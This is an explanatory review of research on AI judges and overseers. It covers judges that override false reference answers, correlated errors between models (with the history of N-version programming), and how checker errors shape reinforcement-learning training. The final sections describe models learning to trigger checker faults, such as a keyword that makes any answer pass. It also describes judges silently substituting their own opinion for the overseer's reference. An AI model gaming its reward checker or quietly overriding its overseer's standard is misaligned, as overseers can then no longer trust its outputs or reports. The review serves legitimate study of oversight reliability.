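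Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow the reference when it is false. They used short factual questions from four collections: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). They made false references in two main ways. A *random swap* uses an answer of the same type, such as a person or a number, from another question. One such swap gives the University of California 126 campuses instead of 10. A *plausible swap* uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The team kept only false references that conflicted with what the judge itself would have answered.

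Each question had a true and a false reference, and a candidate answer written to agree with each, which gives four pairings of reference and answer. The judge should accept the answer if it agrees with the reference in the pairing and reject it otherwise, even when that reference is false. The thirteen judges used the SimpleQA grading prompt, which includes instructions to compare the answer with a "gold target" but none for cases where the target seems wrong.

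With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The separate pairings show that judges failed in different ways. The last four columns give the share of cases in which each judge reached the required verdict:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Required verdict | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | GPT-5 |
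|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Accept | 96.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| True | False | Reject | 97.6% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| False | True | Reject | 85.5% | 42.1% | 24.0% | 91.8% |
| False | False, matching the reference | Accept | 14.0% | 30.3% | 92.7% | 98.8% |

(GPT-4o's first two figures average 97.0%, not the 98.5% that Lee and colleagues report elsewhere, but the difference is too small to affect the result.)

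Lee and colleagues conclude that judges fall back on their own knowledge. A judge that knew every answer and ignored the reference would score 0% in both of the bottom rows, because it would accept the true answer and reject the false one. Llama 3.3 comes closest to this. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of answers in both rows, and rarely accepted an answer unless it was both true and in agreement with the reference. The small Qwen model usually accepted an answer that met either condition.

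A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% with false references, so GPT-4o's score of about 50% doesn't mean that it was guessing.

The random swaps exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because a human or model overseer would seldom give a reference as strange as 126 campuses. Plausible swaps are closer to an honest mistake. With these, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on SciQ and still rejected about 40% of the answers that matched the false reference. On the other three collections, GPT-4o lost up to 13 percentage points and GPT-4.1 lost up to 11, while the other eleven judges each lost less than 6.

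### When the false reference is the judge's own answer

To find out whether the conflict with the judge's knowledge caused these failures, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions first. Where a judge's answer disagreed with the true reference, they used that answer as the false reference. For example, the original reference for a question about the word for the separation of church and state was "separationism". GPT-4o answered "secularism", so that became the new reference.

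The gap in accuracy between the original and replacement references almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that judges can make the comparison correctly when the reference agrees with what they know, which rules out a general inability to follow the instructions.

The result also complicates their explanation. In this test, the original reference conflicts with the judges' answers, so if any conflict made judges unreliable, they should have done worse with the original reference than with their own answers as the reference. They did about equally well with both, so disagreement alone doesn't make judges set the reference aside. The judges had got these questions wrong, and they may have held their answers weakly or recognised the true answer once they saw it.

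Two other results suggest that the drop in accuracy depends on how confident the judge is in its own answer. The drop was larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. On FreshQA, it was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Judges seem most likely to override a reference when they have strong evidence against it, which is also when they are most likely to be right that it is wrong.

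### Whether larger models do better

Lee and colleagues say that greater scale doesn't solve the problem and that it reflects a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their own results support only part of this. The table shows how many percentage points each judge lost when random swaps replaced the true references:

| Judge | SciQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 42.3 | 23.7 |
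| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 49.3 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 57.6 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 44.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 49.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, reasoning version | 40.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, reasoning version | 13.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Among the ordinary Qwen models, the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones and often did worse. Among the reasoning versions, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, the larger model did better on all four collections. GPT-5, one of the thirteen judges, never lost more than 2.8 points on any collection with either kind of swap, so it is hard to call the limitation fundamental.

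The cause of the difference is less clear, because there is only one pair of reasoning models to compare and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in far more than size. Telling an ordinary model to reason is no substitute for using a reasoning model. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict before giving it, its loss on SciQ fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible swaps but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 with random ones. In all 50 cases they read where the explanation had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, GPT-4o had argued from its own knowledge against the reference. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected the matching answer because the enemy should have been Shere Khan.

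Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference, even if it disagreed, reduced the loss with random swaps on SciQ to 34.1 points, compared with 74.3 points with a prompt taken from earlier research. Part of the failure therefore depends on how clearly the prompt ranks the reference above the judge's knowledge, although GPT-5 followed the reference without the extra instruction.

### Evidence from later studies

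GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so these tests can't settle how judges in late 2026 treat a false reference. Later studies have mostly examined whether judges need a reference at all. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages, varying whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. As the title indicates, judges without a reference can pass too many answers.

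How much a reference answer helps a judge depends on the task. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Chance is 0.5. On questions with a single answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. On news summaries, judges given only a correct reference summary scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 they scored with neither a reference nor the article. Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because an article has many acceptable summaries.

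In the same study, Kumar and colleagues ran a test close to giving judges a false reference. They replaced the source with a plausible but wrong document of the same length, and false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Like the judges that Krumdick and colleagues gave subtly wrong references, these judges faulted sound answers for departing from believable but wrong material.

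A judge can also override a reference that nobody has tampered with. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a check of 30 verdicts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer was based on reading this as a question about the actors in the 2003 film. The candidate said that the boy and girl characters have no names, and the judge relied on its own knowledge to accept this. That broke the rule of the test, but the candidate had answered a more obvious reading of the question. Thirty verdicts are too few to estimate how often this happens.

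### What overriding means for the overseer

An overseer that gives a judge a reference answer expects the verdict to show whether the candidate answer agrees with the reference. If the judge overrides the reference, the verdict at least partly reflects the judge's own opinion of the candidate answer. Under the SimpleQA prompt, the judge outputs a single letter, so the overseer can't tell from the output which standard the judge applied.

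Letting the judge override the reference helps only if, on the questions where it does so, the judge is right more often than the reference. Suppose the overseer's reference is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and the judge knows the answer to 750 of those and to 50 of the other 100. If the judge always replaced the reference with its own answer, it would have a correct standard on 800 questions instead of 900. Suppose instead that it replaced the reference only when it was very confident, on 60 questions, and was right on 45 of them while the reference was right on the other 15. It would then have a correct standard on 930 questions, even though it is less accurate than the overseer overall.

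A judge that overrides the reference can also catch a mistake that the overseer and the candidate share. When both gave the same false answer in the SciQ tests, GPT-4o rejected it 86% of the time for random swaps and about 40% of the time for plausible ones. GPT-5 accepted nearly all such answers. Lee and colleagues count GPT-5's verdicts as correct because they follow the reference, but for an overseer that wants true answers they are false acceptances. Overriding helps only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake, and the tests guaranteed this by leaving out false references that the judge agreed with.

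GPT-4o was much less useful when the overseer was wrong and the candidate was right. On SciQ, it accepted only 14.5% of correct answers when the reference was a random false answer, and 6.3% when the reference was a plausible false one. When it overrode the reference, it mostly did so by rejecting answers the reference supported.

An overseer can measure this behaviour before relying on a judge by including some deliberately false references and counting how often the judge follows them. It can also ask the judge separately whether the candidate matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. In the annuities example, GPT-4o identified the error in the reference in its written explanation. That explanation gives the overseer a reason to check the reference, which the word "correct" alone would not.

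## How often overseer and model make the same mistake

How much a match proves depends on how often the overseer and the model both get a question wrong, and how often they then give the same wrong answer (the shared error rate, *c*). In the 1980s, software engineers began measuring how often separately written programs fail together, because some safety systems relied on such programs agreeing.

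### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*N-version programming* means having several people or teams write the same program separately, running every version on each input and using the output that most versions give. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The method was used mostly in safety-critical work because writing a program several times was expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap and people are experimenting with it again.

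Some engineers also proposed using two versions of a program to test each other. They would run both on many inputs and treat the output as correct whenever the two agreed, so they wouldn't have to work out the right output by hand. In this kind of check, one program serves as the overseer of the other.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, tests 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set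 of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed together. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

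Voting still cut failures about 18-fold. In figures they published later, the average failure rate was about 700 per million inputs for a single version and 40 per million for a majority vote of three. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been about 1 per million, a reduction of several hundredfold.

Many of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one version checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing only for an angle of zero, when an angle of 180 degrees also counts. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

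Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions. If so, shared faults make up a growing proportion of the remaining errors as programs improve.

The experiment counted joint failures, not matching wrong answers. A version failed if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so two versions could fail on the same input with different outputs. The result shows that two versions fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, but it doesn't give a value for *c*.

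### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the result reflected careless software development. Avizienis wrote that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and Michael Lyu cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

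In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that independence depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which a count of identical faults doesn't measure. In their experiment, faults in unrelated parts of the code sometimes made programs fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the faults in detail and proposes a model of how different faults produce joint failures. Knight and Leveson also pointed out in their reply that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Testing after acceptance found five more faults in the UCLA programs, two of them identical. This fits the idea that testing leaves shared faults behind, although five faults is a very small sample.

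Another of the former students, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make *similar* errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a correct majority has also failed, because it can no longer do its job. Joseph's narrower definition is the relevant one for an overseer, who can investigate when two different wrong answers produce a mismatch. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs that controlled its slats and flaps. If the outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures.

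The best answer to the criticism was a second experiment, led by NASA, with 20 versions written at four universities. Knight and Leveson report that it led to the same conclusion about independence. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, published the study in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

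### Matching wrong answers from language models

Multiple-choice tests let researchers count matching wrong answers directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the published answers of hundreds of models from Stanford's HELM leaderboard and a Hugging Face leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both answered wrongly.

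| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Matches expected if wrong options were chosen at random | 33% | 13% |
| Matches observed, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |

Most of the earlier calculations use the HELM average as the value of *c*, but *c* varies widely between pairs of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An overseer using one to check the other would have caught almost none of their joint errors.

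On the HELM benchmark, two models were more likely to make the same mistake if they came from the same company, but their accuracy mattered more. In Kim and colleagues' regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points.

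Better models might share more errors for the reason Knight and Leveson suggested, because the questions they still fail have a misleading option that tempts everyone. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions and two strong models give the true answer to all 30. The leaderboard counts these as 30 matching errors. If both models are marked wrong on only 100 questions, 30% of their apparent joint errors come from the key. For two weak models that are both marked wrong on 400, the same 30 questions could account for at most 7.5%. Errors in the key may therefore explain part of the rise in shared errors as accuracy increases.

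### When one model's answers are the key

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a model's answers replace the answer key. For each company on HELM, they used its most accurate model as the judge and marked every other model's answers correct when they matched the judge's. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

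A simple count explains both errors. The judge's false acceptances raise a model's score and its false rejections lower it, so

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(only the model is right)

Suppose the judge is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and wrong answers match 60% of the time. The other figures below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which a weak model knows little that a stronger one doesn't:

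| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 900 |
| Right where the judge is also right | 560 | 780 |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Same wrong answer as the judge | 96 | 48 |
| Marked right by the judge | 656 | 828 |

The weaker model gains 5.6 percentage points and the stronger one loses 7.2, so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to about 17. A model that copied the judge's answers would score 100%. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and model, using questions with known answers. An overseer less capable than the model it checks is like the judge marking the stronger model, and known answers are hardest to get for the questions that such an overseer has to check.

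### When a model agrees with itself

One might expect an overseer that is a copy of the model it checks to share nearly all of its mistakes. Ding (2026) examined this extreme case in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using the coursework of 53 graduate students. The students put questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and collected 50 answers each time, 265,000 in total. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. Ding counted agreement as high if at least 80% of the 50 answers were the same.

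| GPQA results | Most common answer wrong, all cases | Cases with high agreement | Most common answer wrong, high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, same comparison | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |

For GPT-4.1, high agreement among its answers lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The smaller model was slightly more accurate and its answers agreed less often, which made their agreement more informative. Some of the agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of the most common answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 35% for the smaller model.

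The study did not include models trained to reason, so 48% is not an estimate for today's models. Ding also gave 48 of the GPQA questions to three newer Claude models and collected ten answers to each question. Claude Opus 4.7's answers to the same question agreed most often, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This smaller test also compared models from different companies. Of 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. After accounting for each model's preference for certain answer letters, Ding expected 38% of their joint errors to match by chance, but 71% did. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions, so the 10 shared wrong answers made up at least a third of those on which it matched Sonnet. The sample is small, and Ding suspects that some GPQA questions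 are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

### How much of the false agreement is "mechanical"

Repeated answers can agree on a mistake without influencing one another. Suppose that on one question a model chooses the correct option 20% of the time, option B 60% of the time, and the other two 10% each. In 50 independent attempts, B will almost certainly be the most common answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, call this kind of agreement mechanical. They reanalysed Ding's data to find out how much of the agreement behind wrong majorities could be mechanical.

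They first simulated independent answers with the observed accuracy on each question, spreading the mistakes evenly over the wrong options. This simulation reproduced 34% to 55% of the agreement. They then added the model's preference for particular wrong answers, estimated from other runs on the same question, which raised the share to 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models that they sampled themselves, the simulation with these preferences reproduced essentially all of the agreement.

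Low accuracy alone therefore explains at most about half of the agreement. Most of the rest comes from stable preferences for particular mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know what causes those preferences. The independence of individual attempts makes little difference to an overseer. In the example above, two wrong attempts still match 59% of the time because both usually choose B. Only an overseer that prefers different mistakes would lower that figure.

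### Choosing an overseer that fails differently

Using a model from another company seems an obvious way to get different preferences. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. They gave pairs of models the same true and false statements and counted *false agreement*, meaning that both models accepted a false statement. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

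false agreement = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Replacing the overseer with one less similar to the model lowers the second term, but the first term rises if the new overseer is less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity using *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled statements. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With the other type, false agreement was slightly higher in pairs from different families (8.9% versus 8.4%). False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5%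 to 29%, so a model's family is a poor guide to whether it will make a good overseer.

The most accurate judges can have the most strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses, so two wrong verdicts always matched. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and pairs of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

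The formula shows that correlated errors make a match weaker evidence that a verdict is right. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.6% of items, and more than 99% of their matching verdicts are right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of items, and agreement with a second judge raises confidence in a verdict only from 92% to 95%.

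More judges add less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues express this as an *effective number* of judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the actual number. Their main group had five open models, each used with two different prompts. The average correlation of 0.21 reduced these ten judges to about 3.5. The effective number describes how much the average error rate varies, so it doesn't mean that any three or four of them could replace the group.

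Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 on one dataset, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the mixed group's majority was right less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%. On another dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

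### When the majority does worse than the best model

A test of Colombian law shows the same tension between accuracy and diversity. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average may not be comparable with Kim and colleagues' figure for pairs. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model failed would count as 100%.

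The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting would help anyone who didn't know in advance which model was best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. Correlated errors severely limited the benefit. The models' average accuracy was 0.746, and if their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and infer that the group "knows" the answers. That figure is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

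### Where agreement works well

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) makes the strongest case for agreement between models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. To pick the best one, a panel of models from different companies solved the problem without seeing those solutions, and the answer most of them gave decided the choice. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, this method picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most common answer among Qwen's 12.

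Liu also tested four existing reward models trained to score solutions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the panel reached 96.6% and the best reward model 95.6%. On GPQA, the panel reached 35.9% and the best reward model 32.3%. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the panel did significantly better than the other three reward models on both tests. The panel also needed no labelled data.

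Choosing among candidates is easier than verifying one. To choose well, a panel only needs the correct answer to attract more votes than any single wrong answer. To verify an answer, an overseer needs wrong answers to attract very little agreement. Liu's results for unanimous panels of four are therefore the more relevant ones here:

| Test | Possible answers | Same wrong answer from all four | Unanimous answers that were right |
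|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0% of problems | 100% |
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 4 options | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to 10 options | 14.3% | 70.2% |

Liu calls the third column the *shared-error floor*, because no rule based on agreement can detect these errors. In the simplest version of Liu's model, each question has one tempting mistake, and a model that is wrong makes that mistake with probability *s*. The floor for *M* models is then

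floor = *s*ᴹ × P(all *M* are wrong)

This calculation assumes that other mistakes never match, so two wrong models agree with probability *c* = *s*². Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% implies an *s* of about 0.77. Four models that are all wrong would then give the same answer 36% of the time, compared with 4% if they chose at random among three wrong options. Adding models to the panel still reduces false agreement, but far more slowly than it would if errors were random.

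### Why the results differ

The same panel produced all the results in Liu's table, so the differences between the rows come from the questions. In open-ended mathematics problems, a slip in the working can lead to almost any number, so two models seldom reach the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice question supplies the wrong answers, and its author usually meant them to be tempting. How tempting the options are probably matters more than how many there are. Liu attributes the high floor on MMLU-Pro to its ten options forcing mistakes to coincide, but ten options leave more room for different mistakes than GPQA's four.

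Open-ended questions can also have a tempting wrong answer. When every model in Liu's panel made the same error on a GPQA question, the models had applied a common convention where it didn't fit, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. The same mistake would be tempting in a free-form version of the question. Zhang and colleagues also found stable preferences for wrong answers on AIME, where the model writes its own number.

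Liu's figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro call for some caution. The panel's majority was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, although one of its members, Sonnet 4.6, scored 63% on the 48 GPQA questions that Ding used. Liu's set-up may have made the models less accurate than usual or marked some right answers wrong. Such marking errors would make the panel's shared errors look more common than they are.

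The studies also differ in how evenly matched the models are. In the Colombian test, model accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, so an equal vote let weak models outvote strong ones. Liu acknowledges that a panel doesn't beat its best member when the members are very unequal. A panel's benefit is also larger when compared with one model's repeated answers, as in the AIME comparison, than with the best model available.

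Liu adapted the old test of N-version programming, treating two programs as agreeing if they gave identical outputs on a shared set of inputs. When all the programs written for a task agreed, they passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when some disagreed. About one in twenty programs therefore failed those tests even when all the programs for the task agreed.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

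The rate of shared errors varies so much between models and questions that an overseer has to estimate it for its own case. For questions without known answers, Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both must have made the same error. The overseer can detect this without knowing which statement is true.

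Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement. The overseer can detect these six contradictions, which show that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, both models accept only the false statement, and the overseer can't distinguish this from agreement on the truth.

For the median pair of models on each of three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what both models accepted was false. Counting contradictions alone could establish only that at least 2% to 11% was false. This check misses more errors as models become more consistent, because a model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. For consistent models, a low count of contradictions is therefore no evidence that shared errors are rare.

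## What happens when models are trained to match the reference

When an overseer tests a finished model, the comparator's errors matter only as often as the model's answers happen to trigger them. But rewarding a model for matches during training makes it produce more of whatever the comparator accepts, including wrong answers. The harm depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger these errors, and less on how common they are before training.

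### How a match becomes a reward

Most open reasoning models learn through *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which turns the rewards of 1 and 0 for a group of responses to one question into an *advantage* for each response:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

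Suppose two of eight responses match the reference. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each match has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other six has about −0.58. If one of the two matches is a false acceptance, training reinforces that wrong answer as strongly as the correct one. If one of the six mismatches is a false rejection, training makes a correct answer less likely. When all eight responses match, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

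Training favours responses that trigger the comparator's errors, even if the model has no information about how the comparator works. Suppose the model answers 20% of questions correctly, and 2% of its responses have a feature that makes the comparator accept any answer. Responses with the feature always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average. A sound method of solving problems earns rewards only on the questions it solves, whereas the feature earns them on every question where it appears. Training therefore makes the feature more common, and it then earns rewards even more often.

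### Random errors and *J*

A single number, *J*, predicts the effect of errors that occur at random:

*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong answer earns one with probability equal to the false acceptance rate. *J* is the first probability minus the second. It is 1 if the comparator is perfect, 0 if it accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often. A comparator that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.65.

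Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used *J* to predict the course of training. In their simplest model, *w* is the share of wrong answers among a model's responses to a question, and it changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is above 0, wrong answers gradually disappear, however noisy the rewards are. Noise only makes this take longer: at a *J* of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

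To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They checked each program with tests and then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The checker ran programs instead of comparing answers, but this matters little here because the team added the errors afterwards. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training, and these are the averages of five runs after it:

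| *J* | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction at about 0, as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually have reached 20.8%.

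At a *J* of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues' equation explains this result early in training, when most answers are wrong. Accepting 70% of wrong answers then makes the rewards vary a lot, and a larger σ weakens the push towards correct answers. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, σ is about 0.44 with these false acceptances and 0.19 with the false rejections, so learning begins more than twice as fast with the false rejections. Rad and colleagues also think the result supports their theory, but the part they cite is about the last stage of training and predicts the opposite.

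Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of such errors, describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues that rewarded every wrong answer and no correct ones on 40% of the training questions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Reversing 40% of verdicts gives a *J* of 0.2. At 50%, where *J* is 0, the model didn't learn.

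That tolerance doesn't extend to every model or training method. In the same experiments, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. Many training recipes also penalise a model for moving far from its original version. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower *J* puts that point at a lower accuracy, and longer training wouldn't close the gap.

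### Errors a model can learn to trigger

*J* predicts the result of training only if the comparator's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right. In the earlier example, the comparator accepts every correct answer and any answer with a particular feature. If 2% of wrong answers have the feature, *J* starts at 0.98, which is nearly perfect. Once the model learns to include the feature in every response, the comparator accepts everything and *J* falls to 0. The comparator hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 2% to 100% because the model now writes different answers.

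Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where software can always establish the right answer. With an exact checker, training raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. The team then repeated the training with checkers that had deliberate faults:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
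|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or false rejections | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | Slower improvement, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower improvement at first, until the model learns to avoid the fault |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
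| Accepts any answer containing a certain keyword | Improvement stops early, or accuracy collapses |

False rejections did relatively little harm because the model could avoid them and still had to be right to earn a reward. When the checker rejected all English answers, it initially rejected almost every correct answer, but one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. But false rejections can stop learning completely if the model can't avoid them. For example, a checker that rejects every answer on some subject provides no signal for learning that subject.

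Xin's audit found that a real checker also wrongly accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 of 500 in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost all the responses then earned the same reward, so training put little pressure on the model to become more exact.

The team next halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker passed wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start and therefore had a higher *J*, but training with it went worse. An overseer choosing between the two checkers by their initial error rates would have picked the more harmful one. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

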